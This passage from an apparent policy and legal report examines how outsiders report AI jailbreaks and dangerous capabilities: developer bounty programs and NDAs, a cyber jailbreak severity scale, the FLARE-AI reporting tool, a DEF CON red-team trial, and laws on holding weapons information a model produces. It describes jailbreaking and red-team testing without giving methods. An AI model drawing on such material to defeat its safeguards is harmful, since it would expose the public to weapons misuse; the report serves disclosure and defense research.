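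Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. This leaves finders to notify other organizations themselves. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), announcing their reporting tool in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in forms for a dozen organizations could take a day or more. Recipients also want to know whether a finder has published or is about to, because this affects how urgent the case is, but only CERT/CC and Google asked.

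**Material that is illegal to hold.** Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a strict liability crime, meaning that intending only to report it is no defense. A form that prompts reporters to upload evidence can therefore lead them to commit an offense. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database offered guidance on such material in its form, although Google directs people to a separate procedure for illegal content.

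### What the developers accept

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the programs of the leading developers. They concluded that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that researchers had to report jailbreaks related to CBRN weapons through bug bounties with strict entry conditions. A researcher must be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and submit the finding to a company that grades it against criteria the researcher cannot see. The companies' own pages largely support this account.

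OpenAI's bounty covers biology, and its published terms do not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the version that opened in April 2026, a contestant had to find one prompt that would make GPT-5.5 answer five biological safety questions in a fresh conversation without triggering the moderation system. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private program for GPT-5.6 and later models, accepted applications on a rolling basis and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want such programs to run all year and cover many kinds of harm. OpenAI's biology program was already running year-round before their article appeared.

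The five-question challenge tests OpenAI's safeguards against dangers the company has already identified. Someone who discovers an unexpected dangerous capability in the model may have no jailbreak to enter. The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March does not clearly cover such a discovery either. It excludes jailbreaks and refers researchers to OpenAI's private campaigns. It may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the company can take a specific step to fix them, but a dangerous capability may well have no such fix. Any user can also fill in OpenAI's content form, but Longpre and colleagues found that it offered neither anonymity nor a route to public disclosure.

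Anthropic's CBRN bounty is also by invitation. The company's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a round in which participants attacked an unreleased safety system for rewards of up to $25,000. When that round ended in May 2025, Anthropic moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports from people who come across universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media and other public platforms.

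Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside these programs has nowhere to disclose a CBRN jailbreak safely to developers. In its public bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from rewards but asks anyone who finds one to report it by email, with enough detail for staff to reproduce it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about confusing channels is easier to defend, because Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different email address for the same kind of report. The company promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but it is unclear whether that promise covers emailed jailbreaks, which both policies place outside their main scope.

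Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI offer less. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the companies' vulnerability programs, where they exist, exclude jailbreaks and problems with what a model says, and concentrate on conventional security failures, such as access to another user's account. SpaceXAI directs reports about model behavior to the safety inbox from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

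Google says it has this policy because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products, two of which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they receive no acknowledgment. They can also file a legal complaint explaining why the content is unlawful in their country, though Google warns that it may take no action. Both tools are for reporting a particular answer and have no place to explain the method that produced it, so Google could receive hundreds of thumbs-downs for dangerous answers without learning that one jailbreak caused them all.

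Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's reason, pointing out that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's response to the Amazon finding gives their argument some support. By June 30, less than three weeks after the government's directive, the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. But it also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and fixing one technique does not show that the company can keep up with new ones. Google may be right that the general problem will take years, but it could still collect reports in the meantime.

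One outside scorecard barely reflects these differences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Google got the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, which accept jailbreak reports, so the risk assessment grades don't much help someone deciding where to send one.

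### The argument over secrecy

The NDAs in these bounties are broad. The one in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. OpenAI's July announcement also requires an NDA but does not state its terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's agreement as barring disclosure of jailbreaks "(even resolved ones)" outside the program without the company's express consent.

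There is a good case for some secrecy. If a powerful jailbreak is published before the developer blocks it, dangerous people may use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. A jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, so publishing it after the first company's fix can expose the rest. In biology, the answers a jailbreak elicited may remain hazardous even after the fix. Companies also have practical reasons for secrecy. Anthropic gave its participants access to an unreleased system, and OpenAI's five questions would presumably be less useful as a test if they were public.

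Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. They think an NDA should cover harmful answers and complete prompts, but that researchers should be able to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They also want exceptions that let researchers notify government institutions and other affected developers, both of which current agreements can prevent. A researcher who finds that one method gets harmful biological help from four companies' models may have to give up one company's bounty to warn the other three.

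Anthropic is more permissive in its general disclosure policies, where it promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organizations. The CBRN bounty has its own agreement, so it is unclear whether a participant could rely on that promise. Under the general policy, Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell any third party about a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may, with no stated exception for government agencies.

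Some researchers may refuse to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one for the privilege of telling an organization what is wrong with it. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, most comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, were critical, and one person with a relevant interest thought an NDA in this field was a lot to ask. These are anecdotes, and no one has measured how many qualified people stay away. Those who do can still publish on social media, so an agreement meant to keep jailbreaks private may lead some researchers to post them publicly.

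The case for secrecy is also weaker if jailbreaks are plentiful, because attackers can find their own. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Secrecy may still be worthwhile, because searching takes attackers time and may attract the developer's attention.

Under other arrangements, researchers can delay publication without giving it up. Transluce, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of the most severe weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks and those involving biological or offensive cyber capabilities, but its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* preserves its freedom to publish its research. Companies can also publish results without the dangerous details. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI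 Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams shared $55,000 in a 2025 contest and that one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak, but it does not explain how to defeat the defense.

The safety argument therefore supports withholding weapon instructions indefinitely, and withholding a working jailbreak until the affected companies have had time to respond. It gives much less support for hiding that a jailbreak existed, how severe it was, and how long the company took to fix it. Hiding those facts mainly protects the company's reputation, and governments need them to judge whether safeguards work.

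### Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic handles cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 more openly. Anyone can submit one without an NDA through the program it opened on HackerOne after the government lifted the export controls. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that finders may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. The program pays nothing. It also covers only one model and one kind of harm, so it would not accept a finding about biological weapons.

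Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast with the CBRN bounty to outside pressure, since the government had just forced Fable 5 off the market over a cyber jailbreak. The timing supports this explanation. But different rules could also be justified because defenders can often patch the software that a cyber jailbreak helps to attack, while they have no equivalent fix for a new pathogen.

Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak. It runs from CJS-0 (information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The level depends on four scores.

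- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score requires output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of experts' time.
- Breadth is the number of different attacks or targets for which the method works. A method that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone who knows the method needs to turn it into a working attack.
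- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the method. One that is already public gets the full score.

Adding the scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0 regardless of the other answers.

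Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's finding would probably rate the same, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and, in Anthropic's tests, reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic helped write a standard that would probably treat the finding that took its product off the market as trivial. This is a reason for someone without a stake in the outcome to do the grading, though it does not make the standard wrong.

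Comparing a jailbreak with the tools already available is a sensible way to decide how urgently to repair one model's safeguards, but a poor way to measure how dangerous a capability is to the public. If a free open-weight model became able to plan attacks on water utilities, a jailbreak that extracts the same plans from a closed model would score low because attackers have another source, even though more people could now carry out the attack. Someone who downloads the open-weight model and removes its safeguards needs no jailbreak, so the comparison would miss that danger entirely.

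A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets a discoverability score of zero, while one posted on social media gets the maximum. This fits the scale's purpose, because a public jailbreak is more urgent, but a researcher who behaves responsibly may therefore receive a lower severity grade than one who does not.

Anthropic has promised to monitor its main jailbreak channels around the clock and to start temporary countermeasures immediately in the most severe cases. It will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks, so a report to the company may reach officials, although the company decides which reports are significant. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale and want developers to agree on similar scales for CBRN and other catastrophic risks.

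### A trial at a hacker conference

At the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, the organizers of an event called Generative Red Team 2 tested a fuller reporting process on an open model. The process followed Cattell and Ghosh's (2024) proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure. A programming mistake is usually either present in software or not, but a model's answers vary, so someone who reports a flaw has to show that the bad answers occur often enough to matter. Many complaints about models, such as bias, also fall outside the usual definition of a vulnerability.

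The organizers gave each participant a detailed model card, which states what the model is for and what its developer considers within scope. Participants submitted statistical evidence of flaws through a dedicated platform, and an independent panel settled disputes. Zhu and colleagues report that hundreds of red-teamers took part. Longpre and colleagues regard the event as proof that structured testing by outsiders can work at scale.

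The conference trial is good evidence that outsiders will use a reporting process when someone sets it up for them. Reporting is easier at a conference than elsewhere, because the organizers chose the model, defined its scope and had a panel waiting for the results. A hobbyist who downloads a model has none of that, and the model's developer may never have agreed to consider reports.

The statistical standard also needs adjusting for dangerous capabilities. It makes sense for bias, where one bad answer may be a fluke. But if a model gives correct help with a weapon once in a hundred attempts, a determined person can ask a hundred times. A finder who tries to measure the rate precisely may end up with a large collection of weapon instructions. For such cases, a coordinator might reasonably accept a few examples and leave further testing to people with permission to do it.

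*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Appel and 32 other authors, builds partly on the trial. It identifies three obstacles to outside testing: a weak culture of reporting, too few channels and a lack of legal protection for finders. Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommends that developers replace bare email addresses with reporting systems that let finders submit flaws anonymously and still correspond with the company while it investigates. The paper also proposes a standard report form and a central body to route reports. FLARE-AI implements the form and does some of the routing.

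### FLARE-AI as a tool

FLARE-AI's developers released it on July 1, 2026, as a free demonstration website with open-source code. The process works as follows.

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? A yes to the question about abuse material blocks the normal submission and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact.
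2. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types, namely a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The type determines which questions come next.
3. The reporter completes six required fields, covering who is reporting, which system is involved, the kind of flaw, a description, its effects and the time. The reporter can add more detail, in up to 30 fields altogether, and can answer "unknown" where a question calls for specialist knowledge.
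4. The website generates a report in a standard format that computers can process. The reporter can download it without the website storing a copy on its server.
5. The website suggests developers, coordinators and databases that may need the report, and the reporter chooses among them.

Longpre and colleagues list a reporter identifier as a required field and contact information as optional. They originally required contact details but dropped the requirement because it was a barrier to anonymous reporting. Leaving the details out makes it harder for a recipient to ask questions or agree on a publication date, so the website encourages people to provide them.

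One channel is VINCE, the online system that CERT/CC uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists from CERT/CC and from a response team for AI security will review the reports. If a case warrants it, they will arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that have built the model into their products. They can also issue a CVE number and a public notice. This is better than writing to one developer, because someone with experience will look for other systems with the same weakness.

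It is less clear what these specialists would do with a dangerous capability. FLARE-AI accepts any flaw, but Longpre and colleagues' own survey lists CERT/CC as accepting vulnerabilities. If the hobbyist reported that a downloaded model gives competent help with a biological weapon, the answers to the opening questions would be no, yes and no, and the report would go forward. But a CVE number would be of little use to a company that screens DNA orders, and a public notice might help attackers more than defenders.

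The opening questions don't cover weapons information either. Developers and child-safety groups feared that the reporting system itself might distribute abuse material, so they persuaded the designers to build in several safeguards. Some suggested sending the evidence to an authorized body, such as America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and a sanitized report through FLARE-AI. The same split would suit weapon instructions, but someone would first have to designate a body to receive them. For now, a careful finder would have to know to leave the instructions out. The design limits what public databases receive and reserves full technical details for developers, but many people could still see those details.

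The developers also say the tool is for coordination, not legal compliance. It does not prepare reports in the format required by particular regulators, such as the European Union's AI Office. Some recipients have their own ways of passing reports to the authorities. A user who wants to notify a government could choose CISA from the list, though in the survey CISA's form covered security incidents.

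The website was meant to spare finders from sending a report to each recipient individually. At launch, it prepared the report and a list of suitable recipients, but it delivered reports only to the few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Zhu and colleagues said they were working to connect the rest. Until they do, a finder may have to download the report and send it to the remaining recipients one by one.

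FLARE-AI's developers appear to have published no usage figures since then. Their evidence so far comes from the trial sessions, in which security researchers pointed out confusing terms, missing "unknown" options and the lack of a place to explain an uploaded file. The designers fixed these problems. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether the tool leads people to report more flaws and whether it leads recipients to deal with them faster.

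## Legal analysis: when the finding itself may be unlawful to hold or share

A few laws restrict information because of what it contains, so a researcher who has a developer's full permission to test its model may still commit a crime by passing on what the model produced. (Testing without permission raises separate questions under terms of service and computer-access law.) The Congressional Research Service (2003) listed patent secrecy, the Atomic Energy Act and export regulations as the federal controls on scientific information that private people generate. Patent secrecy seldom matters to someone reporting a danger, but the Espionage Act and the statutes on biological and chemical weapons might.

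Most of these laws depend on what a person intended or had reason to expect, which helps researchers who report in good faith. Their legal risk is more likely to come from ordinary habits, such as asking a colleague whether a model's answer looks right.

### Nuclear information that is "born secret"

Most American information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, and officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, however, information can be secret without an official classifying it. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition has no exception for data that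 a private person works out alone, so lawyers call such information "born secret". According to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), the government could hypothetically claim a napkin on which a citizen had sketched a bomb design.

This doctrine covers only nuclear matters, so it does not apply to instructions for a nerve agent, a virus or a malicious program. It probably also does not apply to most information about dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

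Having Restricted Data is not an offense in itself. Under title 42 of the U.S. Code, section 2274 covers communicating it, section 2275 covers acquiring it, section 2276 covers tampering with it, and section 2277 covers disclosures by people with ties to the government.

| Section | Who can commit it | Act | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Anyone | Communicating the data to anyone | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life in prison |
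| 2274(b) | Anyone | Communicating the data to anyone | Reason to believe someone will use the data for either purpose | 10 years, $50,000 fine |
| 2275 | Anyone | Acquiring the data | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life in prison |
| 2276 | Anyone | Removing, altering or destroying documents used in certain nuclear work | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life in prison |
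| 2277 | Present and former federal staff, contractors, licensees and their employees; anyone who conspires | Communicating the data to an unauthorized person | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorized | $12,500 fine |

Someone who prompts a model out of curiosity and keeps the answer lacks the intent that section 2275 requires. Section 2276 should not apply to a finder who deletes a transcript, because it protects documents already used in nuclear production or research.

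Section 2277 has the lightest penalty but may be the easiest for an academic to violate. It covers people who work for a contractor of any federal agency, which includes employees of many universities, and its text does not require that they obtained the data through government work. A professor who shows a colleague a plausible bomb design could violate it without meaning any harm. A hobbyist with no government ties would violate it only by conspiring with someone.

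### The magazine and the student

In 1979, Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from interviews and public sources. The Progressive, a small political magazine, planned to publish his article to show that nuclear secrecy was futile. George Rathjens, an MIT professor, urged the editors not to print it. They dismissed his advice, and he sent a draft to the Department of Energy. The magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, also sent the department a copy, asking it to check the article's accuracy.

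Two days after receiving Day's copy, the department called to say that the article contained Restricted Data. It offered to help rewrite those parts, but the magazine refused, and the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred publication of the restricted parts while the case continued. Judge Robert Warren accepted that some of the facts were public, but found that no public source correctly described the design used in American weapons. He did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he found that the article might help a medium-sized country build one faster.

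The secret became public despite the injunction. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts that physicists at Argonne National Laboratory sent a senator a letter identifying published sources that revealed it. The department classified the letter, and seven newspapers then printed it. After a newspaper published another letter disclosing the secret, the government dropped the case, an appeals court lifted the injunction, and the magazine published Morland's article in November 1979. The appeals court never decided whether the government could constitutionally restrict information that a private citizen had worked out.

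Three years before the lawsuit, John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, had designed an atomic bomb from public information to persuade the government to guard plutonium more carefully. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

Neither Morland nor Phillips went to prison. The government focused on stopping the documents from spreading. Its lawsuit named the magazine, two editors and Morland, but not Rathjens, who had sent it the draft as a warning. His warning is the closest thing in either case to a good-faith report, though one professor's experience is a weak precedent.

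### Could a model's answers be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson, both at Princeton, argue that the same law may apply to AI. A model that writes instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources. They think an open-weight model might itself be "born secret" if users can retrieve nuclear secrets from its weights. With a closed model, the developer can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be restricted.

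Their argument is strongest for a model that readily produces a correct, detailed weapon design that nobody has published. Such a design would resemble Morland's article, which the government considered dangerous because it combined concepts that had never appeared together. It would resemble the article less if the user had to know what to ask, discard wrong answers and join the pieces. Warren emphasized the skill Morland had needed to do this, and nobody suggested that the public library Morland could have used was Restricted Data.

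The department also considers much of what a chatbot can say about nuclear physics harmless. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, officials presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are restricted, and that basic science, the general effects of nuclear weapons and general descriptions of how to produce nuclear material are not. They must also consider how widely known the information is and whether it would help terrorists or a hostile country. They cannot classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to. A useless design, even one presented confidently, would probably not be classified under these tests, although the finder may be unable to tell that it is useless.

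Zhang and Henderson also discuss the required state of mind. They read Warren as taking the magazine's "reason to believe" for granted once the government had shown that the article could do harm. By the same logic, a developer that had publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models would find it hard to plead ignorance. But the magazine's editors had received a more specific warning, because energy officials had told them by telephone and in person that publication would help other countries build the bomb. A similar warning from an official would make any later disclosure by a finder much harder to defend.

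*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights but does protect academic research and text that people create with models. To stop a researcher from publishing, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It might therefore find it easier to restrict the release of a dangerous model than to block a written report about it. A report containing a working bomb design would still give the government one of the strongest possible cases for censorship.

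### Would a report to the government break the law?

A good-faith report should not meet the intent requirements of section 2274. The finder does not want to injure the United States, which rules out 2274(a). To convict under 2274(b), prosecutors would have to show that the finder had reason to believe somebody "will" use the data for harm, which would be difficult if the report went only to officials who guard nuclear secrets. Sending the same pages to a foreign developer would be much riskier, even if the finder only wanted the company to take its model down.

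There is also a technical argument for reporting to the Department of Energy. Section 2274 forbids communication to "any individual or person", and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) excludes the Atomic Energy Commission from its definition of a person. The department inherited the commission's weapons work, so a report to it might not count as communication to a "person". However, the official who opened the report would still be an "individual", so the finder's purpose is a safer defense than this definition.

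Department of Energy rules make secrecy less automatic than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify privately generated information, and must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal details. Secrecy News reports that the department adopted this procedure in 1998 after public-interest groups objected to the government classifying private work. The department published the first notice in June 2001, about an Australian company's laser process for enriching uranium. The owners did not contest the decision.

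Under the same rules, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed classified until the department's director of classification decides otherwise. It is unclear how this presumption fits with the power over private information reserved to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. A defense lawyer could point out that neither official had classified the chatbot's answer. Until a court settles the matter, a finder would be wise to treat a plausible weapon design as restricted.

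A finding is harder to verify lawfully than to report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (RD)* forbids people with access to nuclear secrets from confirming whether suspected secrets in published material are accurate or classified. A correct design is more useful to an enemy once an expert has vouched for it. The rule concerns published material, but officials have the same reason not to tell a finder whether a private transcript is right. People without access can speak more freely, but showing them the transcript is itself a disclosure.

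Anyone may write to the department's classification office with a question about its policies, and the rules forbid retribution for asking. The director tries to answer within 60 days. The inquiry cannot be fully anonymous because the writer must give an address. The protection against retribution covers questions about policy, not the delivery of a suspected bomb design. A finder could still ask how to submit sensitive material, leaving the material itself out of the inquiry.

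Large developers have better contacts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic had worked for more than a year with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. They built a tool to distinguish innocent nuclear questions from attempts to learn about weapons. Zhang and Henderson warn that such private conversations may work for a handful of large companies but not for the smaller developers that will reach the same capabilities later. They want the government to publish thresholds and a clear process. Independent researchers need that guidance even more, and the department does not appear to have issued any.

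### The Espionage Act

The Espionage Act covers a wider range of subjects than the Atomic Energy Act. Its main provision, section 793 of title 18, protects information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is classified. Under 793(e), a person who has such information without authorization may not willfully give it to anyone "not entitled to receive it". If the charge concerns information rather than a document, prosecutors must also show that the person had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum sentence is ten years.

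Under 793(e), it can also be a crime to willfully keep the material and fail to deliver it to the official entitled to receive it. For a finder with a real defense secret, reporting may therefore be safer than doing nothing, provided the report reaches the right official. The statute does not specify who that is, and a general inbox at a government agency might be the wrong place.

Most model outputs are unlikely to qualify as defense secrets. In 1945, an appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had compiled reports on American aviation from public sources, and later courts have generally asked whether the government closely holds the information. The espionage statute is much more likely to cover a model's output if it repeats leaked military files from the training data than if it combines published chemistry papers. The finder may have no way to tell where the output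 came from, so a document that appears to come from the government deserves more caution than a weapon recipe with no obvious source.

### Export controls and foreign colleagues

Export controls can apply to a conversation within one laboratory. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology as well as goods, and under section 734.13, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Sending an email, showing a screen or explaining something aloud can count as a release. Many graduate students and visiting scholars are foreign persons under these rules, which exclude American citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees from the definition.

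Prompting a model on one's own computer is not an export, but showing the answer to a foreign colleague or sending it to an overseas developer may be. Under Commerce Department rules, whether an export needs a license depends on the technology and the country. The regulated technology includes know-how for producing certain pathogens, toxins and chemicals that can be made into weapons. A criminal conviction under these rules requires a willful violation, but the government can impose civil penalties for an innocent mistake. The State Department has separate rules for military technical data, and the Energy Department has its own for nuclear technology.

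Publishing information can take it outside the Commerce Department's export rules. Section 734.7 excludes unclassified technology that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Section 734.8 excludes research intended for publication, if the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions on publishing it. A nondisclosure agreement can therefore weaken a claim to this second exclusion. These exclusions protect ordinary science but are poorly suited to dangerous findings. Showing a chemical recipe privately to one foreign expert may require a license, even though posting it online may put it outside the rules.

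Publishing still carries some legal risk. Section 744.6 separately restricts Americans from knowingly supporting foreign weapons programs, and publishing Restricted Data could violate the Atomic Energy Act. But the government has struggled to use export rules against academic speech. Mark and Scher recount the case of Daniel Bernstein, who challenged the licensing rules for an encryption algorithm in the 1990s. A district court treated the source code as speech, but the case left no binding precedent on how far speech protections extend to software.

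Cybersecurity researchers have a clearer rule. The Commerce Department controls exports of some technology for developing software that breaks into computers, but since 2022 it has exempted vulnerability disclosure, which covers sharing a vulnerability with people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. A researcher can rely on this exemption when asking a foreign software company to fix a bug, but there is no equivalent for asking a foreign biologist to check a model's advice about a toxin. The exemption also might not cover a report that only describes a model's general ability to attack computers, because there may be no particular vulnerability to fix.

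### Biological and chemical weapons

The main American statutes on biological and chemical weapons deal with physical things. Section 175 of title 18 makes it a crime knowingly to develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon". It also makes it a crime to possess an agent or toxin of a type or quantity not reasonably justified by protective work, "bona fide research" or another peaceful purpose. Section 229 similarly bans chemical weapons, but its ban doesn't cover toxic chemicals held for permitted purposes, including research. A transcript is not a biological agent or a toxic chemical, so keeping one is not by itself a crime under either statute.

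The risk rises sharply if the finder tries to verify the answer in a laboratory. Good intentions help under sections 175 and 229, but possessing certain dangerous pathogens also requires government registration. Section 175c bans producing or possessing the smallpox virus without authorization, even for research. A hobbyist who suspects a model has given correct instructions for making a pathogen should not follow them to check.

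Another federal law, section 842(p) of title 18, covers the instructions themselves. It forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about how to make or use one, if the person sharing the information intends that somebody use it for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to do so. An honest report to an agency or a DNA company meets neither condition. Posting the recipe to embarrass a developer probably doesn't either, even if it is reckless.

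British law is stricter about keeping information. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person was a terrorist or wanted to help one. Having a reasonable excuse is a defense, and since 2019 the law has expressly counted academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. A hobbyist can also use this defense but would have to explain why private testing was reasonable.

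The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says that legal restrictions on weapons research also limit studies of how much AI models help people develop weapons, and that researchers use harmless proxy tasks instead. For example, a study might ask novices to grow a harmless microbe using techniques that would also work for a dangerous one. This is safer and easier to defend in court, but someone must then judge how well success with the harmless microbe predicts success with the weapon. An agency that demands proof of a working weapon before taking a report seriously would be asking for evidence that a finder should not produce.

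Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone under these laws for testing an AI model in good faith or for reporting what it produced. This is only mildly reassuring because few such reports are publicly known, so prosecutors may never have had to decide whether to bring charges. The American agencies also do not appear to have published guidance for independent researchers on which outputs they may keep and where to send them.

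### A student with a bomb design

Consider an American graduate student who runs an open-weight model on a laptop. While testing its knowledge of physics, the student receives several pages that look like a nuclear weapon design, with materials and dimensions. The student cannot tell whether the design would work.

The prompts so far are unlikely to be a crime, because the student did not intend to harm the United States or help another country. Asking the model to correct and complete the design would be a bad idea, though. It would add little to the warning, might turn a vague answer into a useful one, and would make the student's purpose harder to explain.

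Keeping one copy offline is defensible while the student arranges a report, provided the delay is short. Backing it up to a cloud service or pasting it into a commercial chatbot for a second opinion would put it on someone else's computers. The student should also note which copy of the model produced the pages.

Asking a physics professor, the natural next step, may be the most dangerous one. If the university has federal contracts, the student's job there may bring the disclosure under section 2277. If the professor is a foreign citizen, export rules may also apply. A professor with a security clearance may have to refuse to comment. The student can instead tell a lawyer or the university's export-control office, in general terms, that a model has produced possible nuclear weapons information.

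The student or lawyer could then ask the Department of Energy how to deliver the pages securely, and wait for an answer before sending them. This is the best-supported route under the Atomic Energy Act, but officials may want the laptop, forbid the student to discuss the details and never reveal whether the design was correct. They cannot recall the model, and the student may have to let them decide whether to contact the site that hosts it.

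If the pages described a nerve agent instead, the Atomic Energy Act would not apply, and an American student could keep the text with much less legal risk. The greater legal risk would come from buying the ingredients. A British student, however, would have to consider section 58 before saving the pages.

### A defense for authorized testers

Britain has faced a more serious version of this problem with child sexual abuse images, which are illegal even to possess. A tester who checks whether an image generator will produce them may commit an offense if it does. In November 2025, the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to give authorized testers a legal defense. Ministers would choose the testers from AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online. The defense would not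 protect unauthorized testers, even those with good intentions.

A similar defense would suit some weapons research. A university laboratory or an organization such as METR could learn in advance which tests it may run, how it must store the results and which officials may see them. For nuclear information, authorization could also solve the verification problem by letting testers consult experts with security clearances. Authorization should at first cover only text and computer files, so that permission to ask a model about a pathogen does not extend to making the pathogen.

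Authorization would do little for the student who unexpectedly discovered the bomb design, because ministers authorize testers before they begin and the student had never applied. Extending authorization to every hobbyist who might make such a discovery would defeat its purpose, since a would-be poisoner could apply too.

American law on child abuse images contains a narrow defense that fits accidental finders better. Under section 2252A(d) of title 18, a person charged with possession can avoid conviction if they had fewer than three images, showed them to nobody else, and promptly either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to law enforcement. A comparable law for weapons information could protect someone who saves one copy, shows it to nobody and quickly delivers it to a designated office. The law would have to focus on how the finder handled the material rather than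 on the number of pages, because a single page might contain everything an attacker needs.

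## Legal analysis: testing without permission, and safe harbors

Suppose a chemist finds a prompt that makes a company's chatbot explain how to produce a toxin, and reports it to the company the same day. Keeping the answer may be lawful, but the chemist probably broke the chatbot's terms of service to get it. Researchers who test without permission also worry about two American laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. They are far more likely to lose an account than to be sued or prosecuted. But the law is unsettled, and since 2024 researchers have been asking companies and Congress for a safe harbor.

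### Terms of service and lost accounts

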